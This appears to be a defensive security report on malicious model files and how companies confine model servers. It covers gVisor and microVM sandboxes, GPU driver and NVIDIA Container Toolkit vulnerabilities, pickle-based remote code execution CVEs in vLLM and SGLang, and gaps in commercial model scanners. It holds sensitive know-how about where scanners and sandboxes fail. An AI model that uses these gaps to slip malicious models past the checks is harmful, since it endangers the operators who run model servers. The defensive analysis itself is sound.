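gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This second kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. If an attacker takes over the Sentry, a seccomp filter still restricts those calls. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates this isolation as weaker than a full virtual machine's, because gVisor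 still relies on the host's operating system. Some programs also fail under gVisor because it lacks certain system calls.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs its own complete Linux kernel. An attacker who compromises that kernel controls only the virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the host. Kata Containers is the best-known software for running containers this way.

Network egress control, which limits outgoing connections, doesn't always follow this order of strength. A model in a microVM with open internet access can still send out every secret it can read. A stronger sandbox may even have weaker network defaults. On Google's service, containers under gVisor can't reach the metadata service, which describes the machine and its project, but containers in microVMs can unless the operator blocks the service's address. Google Cloud also warns that databases and storage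 drivers run outside both sandboxes, so they need their own protection.

### What the limits cost

User permissions, seccomp and Landlock should barely slow a model server, because inference makes few system calls. The main burden is writing the rules and keeping them up to date.

gVisor costs more when a program makes many system calls. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a study of healthcare AI agents, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. On those figures, a model that normally takes a minute to read from disk would take between 72 and 84 seconds. The agents sent their requests to models hosted elsewhere, so the study says nothing about GPUs. gVisor (2023) expects GPU programs to lose little speed because they exchange most data with the GPU through shared memory, which the sandbox doesn't slow down.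 That is plausible, but it comes from the project itself and has no benchmark behind it.

Google Cloud puts the fixed overhead of microVMs at a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory per group of containers. They take one or two seconds to start, compared with less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor. Neither delay matters much for a server that spends minutes loading a model. When customers use gVisor on Intel machines, Google's service by default turns off Hyper-Threading, which lets each core run two threads, but still charges for the idle threads.

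*MaLV-OS* (2025) found that training in virtual machines with direct access to a GPU took 13% longer on average than on the bare machine, across several models and one to eight GPUs. Earlier studies had found almost no difference. The slowdown was larger for recent models on faster GPUs, and part of it came from preparing data on the CPU.

Some virtual machines also encrypt their memory so that the cloud provider can't read it. This protects the model from its host, which is the opposite of confinement, but one product may provide both. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured less than 10% overhead from this protection for a Llama 2 model on an H100 GPU. The overhead is much higher for a server that keeps swapping models, because each one has to be encrypted on its way to the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that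 throughput in that case was 45% to 70% higher without the protection.

### A policy for an inference server

Suppose a company runs one language model on one NVIDIA GPU. An internal gateway passes users' requests to the server, which never needs the internet. The server could work with these permissions and nothing else:

| Resource | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Account | An unprivileged user that cannot gain further rights |
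| Files to read | Python, the framework, the GPU libraries, this model's folder, and system entries describing the processor and GPU |
| Files to write | One temporary folder with a size limit, and shared memory |
| Devices | `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, `/dev/nvidia0`, and basic ones such as `/dev/null` |
| Incoming connections | Port 8000, from the gateway only |
| Outgoing connections | None, including name lookups and the metadata service |
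| Local sockets | Between the server's own processes |
| New programs | None once the model starts to load |
| System calls | Those that testing showed to be necessary |
| Memory and processes | Fixed maximums |

A launcher has to apply these limits before the model loads. The policy forbids starting new programs, so it also blocks the compiler that some frameworks start to build GPU code the first time they run a model. The company can run the compiler on a test machine beforehand and ship the compiled code with the server.

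This policy would stop the fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found. The kernel would block its command shell from starting, and if the attacker rewrote the code to connect directly from Python, the network would block the connection. The policy would also have kept the attack on Ollama from sending out the stolen memory.

Hostile code inside the server shares memory with users' requests, so it can still read them and change the answers. An attacker who is also a customer could send a secret phrase and receive other customers' text in the reply. Egress control can't prevent this because replies have to leave the server. The company can limit the damage by running separate servers for groups of customers whose data must not mix.

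NVIDIA describes a sandbox for AI agents that combines Landlock, seccomp, an unprivileged user and a proxy that blocks network traffic by default. According to NVIDIA, this combination is practical with a GPU attached. Adding a GPU relaxes none of these limits.

### Training jobs, notebooks and downloads at start-up

A training job needs more access than an inference server because it has to read a dataset, save checkpoints and often exchange data with other machines. The policy can limit network traffic to the job's own machines and writes to one output folder. Hostile code in the job can still save a malicious checkpoint to that folder, so that loading it compromises another machine. The company should therefore send its own checkpoints through the same admission gate as downloaded models.

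Large training jobs may also need features that a sandbox lacks. Many large training clusters depend on RDMA, which lets machines read each other's memory directly, but Google's sandbox doesn't support it. Its microVMs don't support GPUs.

Sandboxing only the untrusted training code can also add substantial overhead. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) tested a system that did this and passed the model and its updates between processes. Sandboxing accounted for 1.9% to 56.2% of the end-to-end overhead. For one small image model, the share rose from 8.8% to 18.0% as the batch size grew from 64 to 1,024. The share was smaller for larger models, where computation takes up more of the time.

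The example policy does not work for notebooks. Data scientists routinely run new code, install packages and open data, so a list of permitted programs would constantly interrupt their work. It makes more sense to run the whole notebook in a virtual machine with short-lived credentials. An untrusted model can then load in a separate sandbox that has no credentials or network access and returns only a safetensors copy.

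A server that downloads its model at start-up needs internet access just before it may run hostile code hidden in the model. Allowing connections only to Hugging Face isn't enough, because an attacker can have an account there and the code can upload stolen data to it. The company should separate downloading from loading. A helper program with network access downloads and verifies the files but never loads them. The server, which has no outgoing access, then loads them from a read-only folder. KServe already uses a helper program for downloads, so this needs no new design there.

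### Why GPUs weaken the boundary

Part of a GPU's driver runs in the host's kernel with full privileges, and every container that uses the GPU sends requests to that driver. An attacker in one container who sends a request that triggers a flaw in the driver may gain control of the kernel, even if the container's file and network access is locked down.

gVisor can replace most of Linux with its own code but can't replace NVIDIA's driver. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it copies GPU requests from the container and passes them to the real driver with little change. It exposes only three kinds of NVIDIA device file, and its seccomp filter blocks request types it doesn't support. A flaw in an unsupported feature is therefore out of reach, but one in a supported feature is as dangerous as it would be without gVisor. The sandbox also doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU reads and writes.

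gVisor's developers tell users to update NVIDIA drivers promptly. This can be awkward because each gVisor release works only with particular driver versions, chosen to match those on Google's service. A company that runs its own machines may have to wait before it can install a driver with a security fix. Google Cloud also advises against sharing one GPU between sandboxed workloads by giving them turns, because the GPU does not fully isolate them.

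A virtual machine can avoid the shared driver by taking over a whole GPU. NVIDIA documents such a setup for Kata Containers. The driver then runs in the virtual machine's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gains control of that machine and not the host. Each virtual machine needs its own GPU, which is wasteful for small models.

The software that connects containers to GPUs is another weak point. On most systems this is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container take full control of the host. When a container started, the toolkit ran a privileged helper, called a hook, to prepare the GPU libraries. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions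 on environment variables, the settings that affect how a program runs. The hook took these settings from the container image, so whoever built the image could influence a privileged program outside the container.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, and operators who couldn't update could switch off the hook. Seccomp or Landlock rules on the model server would not have helped, because the hook ran outside the server's process.

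The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and Wiz calls it critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* accepts the score but rates the flaw only "Important", since an attacker first needs access to a container on the machine. Wiz's rating makes sense for a cloud provider that lets strangers run their own images next to other customers' data. Red Hat's makes sense for a company that puts downloaded weights into images it builds itself. Such a company is much less exposed, because a model file alone doesn't control the image's settings.

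The toolkit has had several such flaws. In 2024, Wiz reported another that allowed complete takeover of the host (CVE-2024-0132). GCVE records that NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23359 in February 2025 by no longer placing certain libraries from the container in the default library path. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a 2026 flaw that let an attacker change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. Version 1.19.1 fixes it. Wiz concludes that "containers are not a strong security barrier" and recommends using at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. These flaws support that advice for GPU servers that run other people's images.

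### Inference servers that exchange pickled objects

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that pass data to one another. Lumelsky (2025), of the security company Oligo, reports in *ShadowMQ* that several popular inference servers used pickle for these messages and accepted them over network sockets without checking who sent them. Anyone who could reach such a socket could run code on the server. Lumelsky also found thousands of sockets of this type open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers.

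These attacks start with a network message and don't need a malicious model file. They can undo confinement. If hostile code in one process can send a pickle to another process with broader permissions, it gains those permissions.

The flaw spread because developers copied code between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a server for language models, begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. The projects fixed the problem in different ways:

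| Software | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Accepts only messages with a code made from a shared secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format |

NVIDIA's fix blocks outside attackers but may not stop a malicious model, since code running in one of the server's own processes could read the key and use it. Replacing pickle removes the problem in both cases.

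Lumelsky judged SGLang's fixes incomplete in November 2025, and disclosures in 2026 confirmed this. In March, CERT/CC disclosed two more SGLang sockets that accepted pickles from anyone. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported a socket that was open to all network interfaces by default. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the same mistake in another component. By then, SGLang's developers had started to move to msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

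Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more flaws. In one of them, SGLang could fall back to unrestricted pickle when it loaded weights from a Hugging Face repository, so a malicious model file could run code on the host. None of the flaws from May and July had a patch when CERT/CC announced them. The main advice was to block access to the server from untrusted networks, which is a form of confinement.

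The flaws from May and July also make a good test for the example policy. These results are worked out from the descriptions, and nobody has tried the attacks against it:

| Flaw in SGLang | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|
| An internal socket accepts pickles from anyone (CVE-2026-7301, CVE-2026-14890) | Outsiders can't reach the socket |
| An upload can write a file anywhere the server can (CVE-2026-7302) | The file can go only in temporary storage |
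| A request can make the server read local files and contact internal services (CVE-2026-15974) | Only the permitted files are readable, and outgoing connections fail |
| Loading weights can run pickle code (CVE-2026-15976) | The code runs, but within the limits |
| An outsider can make the server send out its weights (CVE-2026-15978) | The transfer has no route to the attacker |
| An information page reveals the server's keys (CVE-2026-15977) | No protection if the gateway forwards the request |

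The policy helps with every flaw except the last, and its author could have written it without knowing about any of them. Because the policy treats everything arriving from the gateway as legitimate, the gateway should forward only the requests that users need.

### What developers fix at run time

Public discussions suggest that few AI projects use limits this strict. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security-related posts from Hugging Face and GitHub and read a sample of 753. They recorded both the problems and the solutions that developers proposed or adopted:

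| Type of solution | Share of sampled posts |
|---|---|
| Managing dependencies | 23.6% |
| Safer code and execution | 16.5% |
| Safer infrastructure and deployment | 13.8% |
| Runtime and environment settings | 11.4% |

Most fixes in the last category don't confine processes, despite its name. Typical ones free memory before the GPU runs out, switch connections to an encrypted protocol, or resolve conflicts between software versions. Confinement appears mainly under infrastructure, as in a proposal to run Ollama's container without administrator rights. Developers also discussed sandboxes, but Nguyen and colleagues found that few adopted them because they were too complex.

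Developers see the underlying problems. Unsafe deserialization came up 85 times in the sample, and one user called automatic downloading in Hugging Face's Transformers library a "security hole". Another reported that over a thousand copies of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, were open to the internet because people had used a network option without understanding it. The study covers only open-source projects, and companies may confine the same software on their own servers without discussing it publicly. But a company that installs one of these projects shouldn't expect it to be tightly confined by default.

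### Should a posture tool enforce the limits?

The platform is better placed than a posture tool to enforce limits. Only the kernel can block a system call, and Kubernetes or the virtual-machine software already controls how each container starts. To do the same, a posture tool would have to install its own privileged component on every machine. Such components are risky. One mistake in a privileged helper in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gave containers control of the host.

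Enforcing limits on model servers protects them sooner than reporting violations does. If a tool only reports a problem, the server stays exposed until someone fixes it, which may take a busy team weeks. The platform can prevent most of this exposure by refusing to start any model server that lacks the required limits. The posture tool can supply the rule and check that the platform applies it.

Tan and colleagues propose an admission gate that reads the permissions a publisher declares and applies restrictive defaults for network and file access. They leave sandbox monitoring to other tools because a robust sandbox takes so much engineering. However, a malicious publisher could request internet access, so the company should set its own limit on permissions and review any request that exceeds it.

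Verifying confinement takes more than reading settings. A container's configuration may specify a limit that the machine's kernel is too old to support. Landlock rules often don't appear in the configuration, since the program or its launcher applies them after the container starts. A network rule may fail to cover an address, as with the metadata service in Google's microVMs.

A more reliable check is to run a harmless test program under the same limits as the model server. The program tries to open a forbidden file, start a shell, contact an outside address and reach the metadata service. All four attempts should fail, and the posture tool should raise an alert if any succeeds. The company should repeat the test after every change to the kernel, the GPU driver or the policy. An agentless posture tool can't run the program itself, but it can have the platform run it and collect the results.

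## What current products deliver

Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, JFrog and HiddenLayer offer products that parse model files to look for malicious code. Their documentation for these scanners doesn't describe checking a publisher's cryptographic signature or limiting the process that later loads the model. Google's posture product monitors some AI software as it runs, but its list of features doesn't include parsing model files.

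A product can check only the models in its inventory. Asset discovery, the one function that all posture tools share, finds an organisation's models and the software around them.

### How posture tools find models

Suppose a company has three copies of one language model. It has registered the first in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and running models. The second runs in vLLM on a rented GPU machine, and the third in Ollama on a developer's laptop.

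The registered copy of a model is the easiest to find because cloud providers' programming interfaces list a customer's resources. A posture tool with a read-only account can use them to retrieve every registered model. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* describes a search page that lists these models and can filter for those with security findings.

The second copy may appear in the cloud provider's list only as an ordinary rented machine. Google Cloud's *AI Protection overview* separates "declarative" assets, which an AI management service already tracks, from "inferred" ones, which are general-purpose computers and storage that handle AI work. It also has a category for programs that only call a model through an interface. A tool has only indirect evidence that a rented machine is running a model, so it will probably miss some of these machines.

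A tool can also find the second copy by searching source code for AI libraries and model names, or by searching a company's package registries for model files. JFrog's *ML Models* describes a scanner, Xray, that finds model files in dedicated model repositories, in general-purpose ones and inside Docker container images. But if the vLLM server downloads its weights at start-up, the container image holds no model file, so the tool has to find the model's name in the code or settings.

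Neither method covers the laptop. An endpoint agent, a small program that runs on an employee's computer, can report the model file and the Ollama process, but only if someone has installed it there. Some vendors now combine several methods, and Qualys' *TotalAI Release 2.0* (2026) promises one inventory covering cloud services, code, online business applications and employees' laptops.

A network scan needs no software on the laptops it checks. The scanner sends a request to each address and compares the reply with a database of known replies, or fingerprints. An Ollama server, for example, answers a simple web request with the words "Ollama is running". The scan misses an Ollama server that accepts connections only from its own machine.

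*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the mainstream fingerprint databases used by conventional network scanners largely lack entries for AI software, much of which is newer than the databases. A scanner may therefore find a web service without recognising it as Ollama.

The second gap is in matching versions. A scanner normally checks whether a program's version falls within the range affected by a known flaw, which works only if the versions have a clear order. Many AI projects don't number their versions regularly. The model-running program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as `b7824`, while other projects publish development snapshots such as `2.3.dev` or a `latest` tag that points to different software over time. According to Yang and colleagues, a tool that expects ordinary version numbers will either stop with an error or give a wrong result without warning.

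Suppose llama.cpp's developers fixed a flaw in build `b10000`, and a tool checks whether an installed copy of `b7824` has the fix. A tool that compares the names as text would place `b10000` before `b7824`, because 1 comes before 7, and would wrongly report the older build as fixed. The `latest` tag contains no build number to compare, so the tool would need the digest of the installed software.

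Yang and colleagues don't report how often these errors happen, and they work at Tencent, which publishes its own scanner for AI software. The gap probably matters more for model servers and agent platforms than for PyTorch or Keras, whose releases mostly have regular version numbers. Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the worst exposures, such as a model server that anyone can use without a password, don't involve a flawed version.

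### Who owns the scanners

Several scanning companies have been acquired. Palo Alto Networks now owns Protect AI, which developed the open-source ModelScan and a commercial scanner called Guardian. According to AppSec Santa's product guide *Protect AI Guardian*, customers now get Guardian as part of Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto's AI security suite. The sample code in Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* still names the scanning client `guardian`. A company that compares a Prisma AIRS result with Protect AI's label on Hugging Face is therefore probably not getting two independent assessments.

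Google agreed to buy Wiz in March 2025. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024. An older Robust Intelligence guide, *Securing Model Supply Chain Risk with File Scanning*, describes a scanner that handled pickle-based formats and worked only on registered Hugging Face models.

On 2 November 2026, CrowdStrike announced agreements to buy two more companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) cites reported prices of $400 million and $95 million. CrowdStrike expects both deals to close in the fourth quarter of its 2027 financial year. Fiddler records and explains what AI agents do, while Dreadnode tests models and agents with known attacks such as jailbreaks. As Otto describes them, neither product parses model files.

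HiddenLayer has raised money instead of selling itself. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reports that the company plans to invest in protecting AI coding agents as they run. This plan, like CrowdStrike's purchases, suggests vendors now see more demand for controlling agents than for inspecting model files.

### The products compared

The table below covers products as of early December 2026 and gives the date of each product's documentation if it is dated. "Documented" means that technical documentation describes the feature. "Marketing" means that the feature appears only in promotional material. "Not found" means that the technical documentation for the product's model scanning or AI posture features doesn't mention it. "Not checked" means that the comparison did not cover the relevant documentation, so the product may well have the feature.

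| Product | Parses model files | Shows which files it didn't scan | Verifies signatures or attestations | Acts on running processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud (2026 preview) | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Google Security Command Center (August 2026) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Documented: watches agents |
| Wiz (undated) | Marketing | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
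| Palo Alto Prisma AIRS (October 2025 to May 2026) | Documented | Reviewer's account only | Not found; marketing mentions provenance checks | Not found |
| Palo Alto Cortex Cloud (undated) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Marketing: watches |
| JFrog Xray (undated) | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| HiddenLayer Model Scanner (September 2025) | Documented | Documented | Not found; infers lineage | Not found |
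| CrowdStrike Falcon (November 2026) | Marketing: looks for models in containers | Not checked | Not checked | Marketing: watches, and can stop agents |
| Cisco, formerly Robust Intelligence (older guide) | Documented for pickle-based formats | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Snyk | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The label "Documented" is evidence that a feature exists, but not that it works well. HiddenLayer's documentation is more than a year old, so its current product may do more than the table shows.

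### Which formats the scanners cover

Four vendors publish enough detail to compare the formats they support. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats* lists the most, including specialised formats for Huawei and Rockchip processors. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* is more precise because it gives the file types the scanner checks for each kind of attack.

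JFrog Xray recognises files with 24 different extensions, but for most purposes recognition only adds the model to an inventory. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine model types that JFrog scans for malicious code. JFrog scans these models on Hugging Face every few hours and adds the results to a database of known malicious models. If a company stores a pickle file that its own staff made, Xray can identify the format but doesn't check the file for malicious code.

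JFrog has a separate command for local files. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* describes it as a beta version that covers some additional types, including `.keras`. This is what the four vendors list for malicious-code scanning:

| File | Microsoft | Prisma AIRS | JFrog | HiddenLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle and PyTorch | `.pkl` and `.pt` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keras `.keras` | Not listed | Yes | Local command only | Yes |
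| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| ONNX | Yes | Yes | Inventory only | Yes |
| GGUF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safetensors | Yes | Yes | Inventory only | Yes |
| Skops | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Python files beside the weights | Not listed | Not listed | Not covered | Recognised but not scanned |

The last row shows the most important gap, because `trust_remote_code=True` lets such files run and none of these model scanners is documented as examining them. A general source-code scanner might examine them, but the company would have to know to run one on a model repository.

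HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Release Notes* record a detection, added in March 2025, for configuration files that make the loader fetch code or model files from somewhere else. Without this check, a scan of the original repository would miss whatever the loader fetched. Palo Alto Networks similarly lists malicious settings in configuration files that accompany safetensors weights.

HiddenLayer's documentation describes SavedModel as vulnerable to attacks that read files, but lists only ONNX among the file types checked for these attacks, so its coverage of SavedModel is unclear. Microsoft's list of file types omits `.bin`, `.pth` and `.ckpt`, all common extensions for PyTorch checkpoints. Its scanner may recognise these files from their contents, but the documentation doesn't specify whether it does.

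Vendors also disagree about which formats need scanning. Wiz's *Malicious AI Models* groups ONNX with safetensors as a format that stores data without embedded execution paths. HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks look for hidden backdoors in ONNX graphs, and HiddenLayer also looks for file paths that lead outside the model's folder. Wiz is right that ONNX is much safer than pickle, but ONNX files still need checking for these file paths.

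### When a scanner skips a file

A model with no findings may be clean, or the scanner may never have examined it. HiddenLayer has distinguished these cases since June 2024, when it introduced an "Unsupported File" status. The scanner's closing message lists each unsupported file and the type of error.

In February 2025, HiddenLayer reduced the number of these errors by having its scanner recognise common files, including Python scripts, shell scripts and JSON files, without scanning them. This makes sense for a scanner that customers run on whole repositories full of documentation, but it means a Python file that can run during loading no longer triggers the "unsupported" status.

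Microsoft can't scan files larger than 10 gigabytes, and its documentation doesn't cover what customers see when a model exceeds the limit. Publishers often split large safetensors models into smaller files, so many will fall under the limit. But a GGUF model is usually a single file, and one with 70 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up about 35 gigabytes. Microsoft also doesn't support registries that use a private network link, which security-conscious companies are especially likely to use.

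Microsoft scans registered models once a week, so a model registered just after a scan can be in use for almost seven days before its first scan. Developers can avoid the delay by running Microsoft's scanner from the command line as part of their build process.

Palo Alto Networks lists only two outcomes for one of its integrations, allowed and blocked. AppSec Santa's guide describes a command-line version of the company's Guardian scanner that returns 0 when a model passes, 1 when it breaks a rule and 2 when the scan fails. A build script that stops only on a 1 would therefore let through any model whose scan failed.

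Google's *Sensitive Data Protection* service searches stored files for personal data, not malicious code. Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes* lists AI model files, including `.ckpt`, `.gguf` and `.safetensors`, as "Not scanned at this time".

### What products call provenance

In its datasheet for *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security*, Palo Alto Networks promises "provenance checks" that admit only verified models, but the documented rules are more limited. One checks whether Hugging Face has verified the organisation that published the model. This helps against lookalike names, such as `facebook-llama` instead of the real `meta-llama`, but doesn't detect changes to the model's files.

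Another Prisma AIRS rule checks where the model is stored. By default, it approves Amazon storage, Google storage and the root directory of the local computer. Because the rule checks only whether a model's address starts with an approved location, these defaults should accept almost any model in either cloud service or on the local disk. A company has to enter its own storage locations for the rule to exclude many models.

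Even a strict location rule would not detect a model that an attacker replaced inside an approved storage bucket, but a signature check would.

HiddenLayer's release notes from August 2025 say that its Model Genealogy feature gives information about a model's architecture and ancestry, for ONNX and safetensors files. A datasheet in CrowdStrike's online store also claims that HiddenLayer tracks lineage from training through fine-tuning and identifies unauthorised changes. Model Genealogy could help a company spot a model with a false name, but not a malicious wrapper around genuine weights.

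HiddenLayer also produces an AI-BOM for every model it scans, but for signatures it directs readers to the separate open-source `model-signing` package. Users who want a posture dashboard to show that a publisher's signature is valid will probably have to run that package and import the result.

### Blocking a model, watching a process

Vendors often use "block" to mean refusing a model before deployment. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* describes a design in which customers group rules by source and make each rule blocking or non-blocking. For example, they could block any research model from Hugging Face that runs code when it loads, but only warn about one whose licence is missing.

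Some rules are less flexible. The check for unknown TensorFlow operations, for example, can only block or permit all of them. A team that needs one custom operation has to permit every unknown operation within that group of rules, though it can limit the risk by giving the model its own group.

A scanner doesn't necessarily block the models it flags. Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models* says that developers who use the company's Python kit are responsible for enforcing the scan's decision. Microsoft offers a build pipeline check that can keep an unsafe model from reaching a registry, and recommends scanning every model before pushing it. Both arrangements can work as an admission gate, as long as developers have no other way to deploy a model.

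None of this limits what a model can do once someone has admitted it. Palo Alto Networks markets *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security* as a product that "contains" threats before production, which appears to mean keeping bad models out rather than restricting the process that loads them.

A preview feature in Google's product monitors agents running on Google's Agent Runtime service and reports events such as an unexpected command shell, a reverse connection to an attacker or an attempt to escape from a container. The fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face started a command shell, so this kind of monitoring might have detected it. But the documentation covers only agents on that service, so a company that runs vLLM on machines it rents itself would need another monitoring tool.

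Google also deploys its configuration rules in "detective mode", so they report a bad setting but don't prevent it. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch lets a person stop any AI agent from outside the model, but it doesn't confine execution, because malicious code can do damage before anyone reacts.

### What independent tests cover

Lan and colleagues tested only open-source scanners, as did Ali and Case in their comparison of static scanners, so their results don't necessarily apply to commercial products. For example, ModelScan and Guardian came from the same company, but Palo Alto may have given Guardian better rules or a more tolerant parser. Guardian may also have kept some of ModelScan's weaknesses. The published results for ModelScan can't show which of these is true.

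Digregorio and colleagues' test on Hugging Face included two commercial scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog. Both made mistakes, but the test used too few files to estimate a detection rate.

According to its documentation, after JFrog finds code that runs during loading, it uses a second system to decide whether the code is malicious, which should reduce false alarms. In that test, JFrog still labelled the researchers' harmless Lambda layers unsafe. It may have improved the system since, and it warns in its documentation that its verdicts can differ from Hugging Face's labels.

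Neither test covers a complete AI-SPM product, from finding a model to acting on the result. Other tests may exist, so a buyer should ask the vendor for one and check who chose the files, who paid for the test and how failed scans were counted.

Vendors' own statistics mostly describe volume. In 2025, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported that the company had scanned 4 million models in its work with Hugging Face. Palo Alto Networks advertises more than 3 million prescanned items, over 35 formats and a response time below 200 milliseconds. None of these figures shows how many attacks a scanner missed. The response time is probably the time needed to look up a stored scan result, since just reading a file of several gigabytes usually takes longer.

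A buyer can learn a good deal from a small trial that needs no real malware:

| Trial | Result to look for | Reason to try it |
|---|---|---|
| A model file of 11 gigabytes | A clear "not scanned" status | Microsoft's limit is 10 gigabytes |
| A pickle file cut off halfway | An error, not an empty list of findings | Some integrations list only "allowed" and "blocked" |
| A pickle file made by the company's own staff | A scan result, not just an inventory entry | Xray checks only public models for malicious code |
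| Safetensors weights with a Python file beside them | A warning about the Python file | HiddenLayer recognises such files without scanning them |
| A signed model with one changed byte | A failed signature check | None of the four scanners documents such a check |
| A test program that tries to start a shell | A refusal by the operating system | Monitoring would only report the attempt |

The company should also scan the ordinary models it already uses and count the alerts. If a scanner passes every test in the table but flags half of the company's YOLO models, the company will soon add an exception for all of them.

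### One platform or several tools

Security companies are increasingly selling the three capabilities as parts of one platform. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of much of 2026. Wiz gives the clearest technical reason, which is that a platform with both the scan result and a map of permissions can identify which risky model files are urgent. A risky file on an isolated test machine may not matter much, but the same file on a server that can read customer records needs immediate attention. Wiz promises to make this distinction without "introducing separate security tooling".

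A single platform also makes it easier to respond. According to Microsoft, when its scanner detects malware with high confidence, it raises an alert in the system that a company's security staff already use. The staff don't have to learn another product or check a separate dashboard.

Important information can be lost when results pass between products. DefectDojo, which collects findings from many security tools, can import HiddenLayer's results in SARIF, a standard format for scan reports. SARIF can record whether a check failed, passed, remained open or did not apply, but DefectDojo imports only the failures. In its list of findings, a model that HiddenLayer could not fully assess may therefore look the same as one that passed. JFrog has a similar gap between its own products, because results from its local command don't appear in its main platform.

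One argument for separate tools is that a company with models in several places may need more than one scanner, even if it buys a platform. Microsoft's registry scans work only on models in Azure Machine Learning, and Palo Alto Networks' *Scan a Hugging Face Model* excludes private Hugging Face repositories. Some products do cover several locations. Palo Alto Networks (2026) lets customers scan models in Amazon, Microsoft and Google storage and in JFrog's Artifactory.

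Separate tools are easier to replace. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, publishes a model registry called Bailo that passes each uploaded file to the scanners its operator has set up. GCHQ's *Scanning Files* lists ClamAV and ModelScan as the defaults. An operator who finds a better scanner can add it without moving the models or changing the approval process. One candidate is Spectra Assure, which parses model files without loading them into a framework.

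Large vendors have also bought scanning from specialists. In 2024, Dang, a vice-president at HiddenLayer, described how Microsoft used HiddenLayer's scanner to check open models before adding them to Azure's catalogue. Microsoft now has its own scanner, but warns that its AI plan may not include it after the preview ends. A company whose whole process for admitting models depends on that scanner could then have to pay extra or find a replacement.

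Keeping some functions apart also improves security. If a scanner held the company's signing key, an attacker who took control of it through a flaw in its parser could sign a malicious model and get it past every later signature check. The signing system should run on another machine and accept only a scan result tied to the file's digest. A vendor could build that separation into one platform, but a buyer would have to confirm it.

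Having more scanners is a weaker reason to use separate tools, since adding them brought no benefit in Lan and colleagues' test. A second scanner is useful when it covers a format the first one misses or uses a different method, such as running the model under observation.

According to their current documentation, none of the scanners does more than parse model files, so a company that also needs to validate provenance and confine execution is safer with separate tools. The posture tool can still combine the results. For each model, it should record the file's digest, the scanner's name and version, the verdict (including "not scanned"), the identity behind any valid signature, and the result of the latest confinement test. A company that runs everything in one cloud and uses only safetensors models with standard architectures has less to connect, and may reasonably prefer its cloud provider's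 platform with a signature check added.
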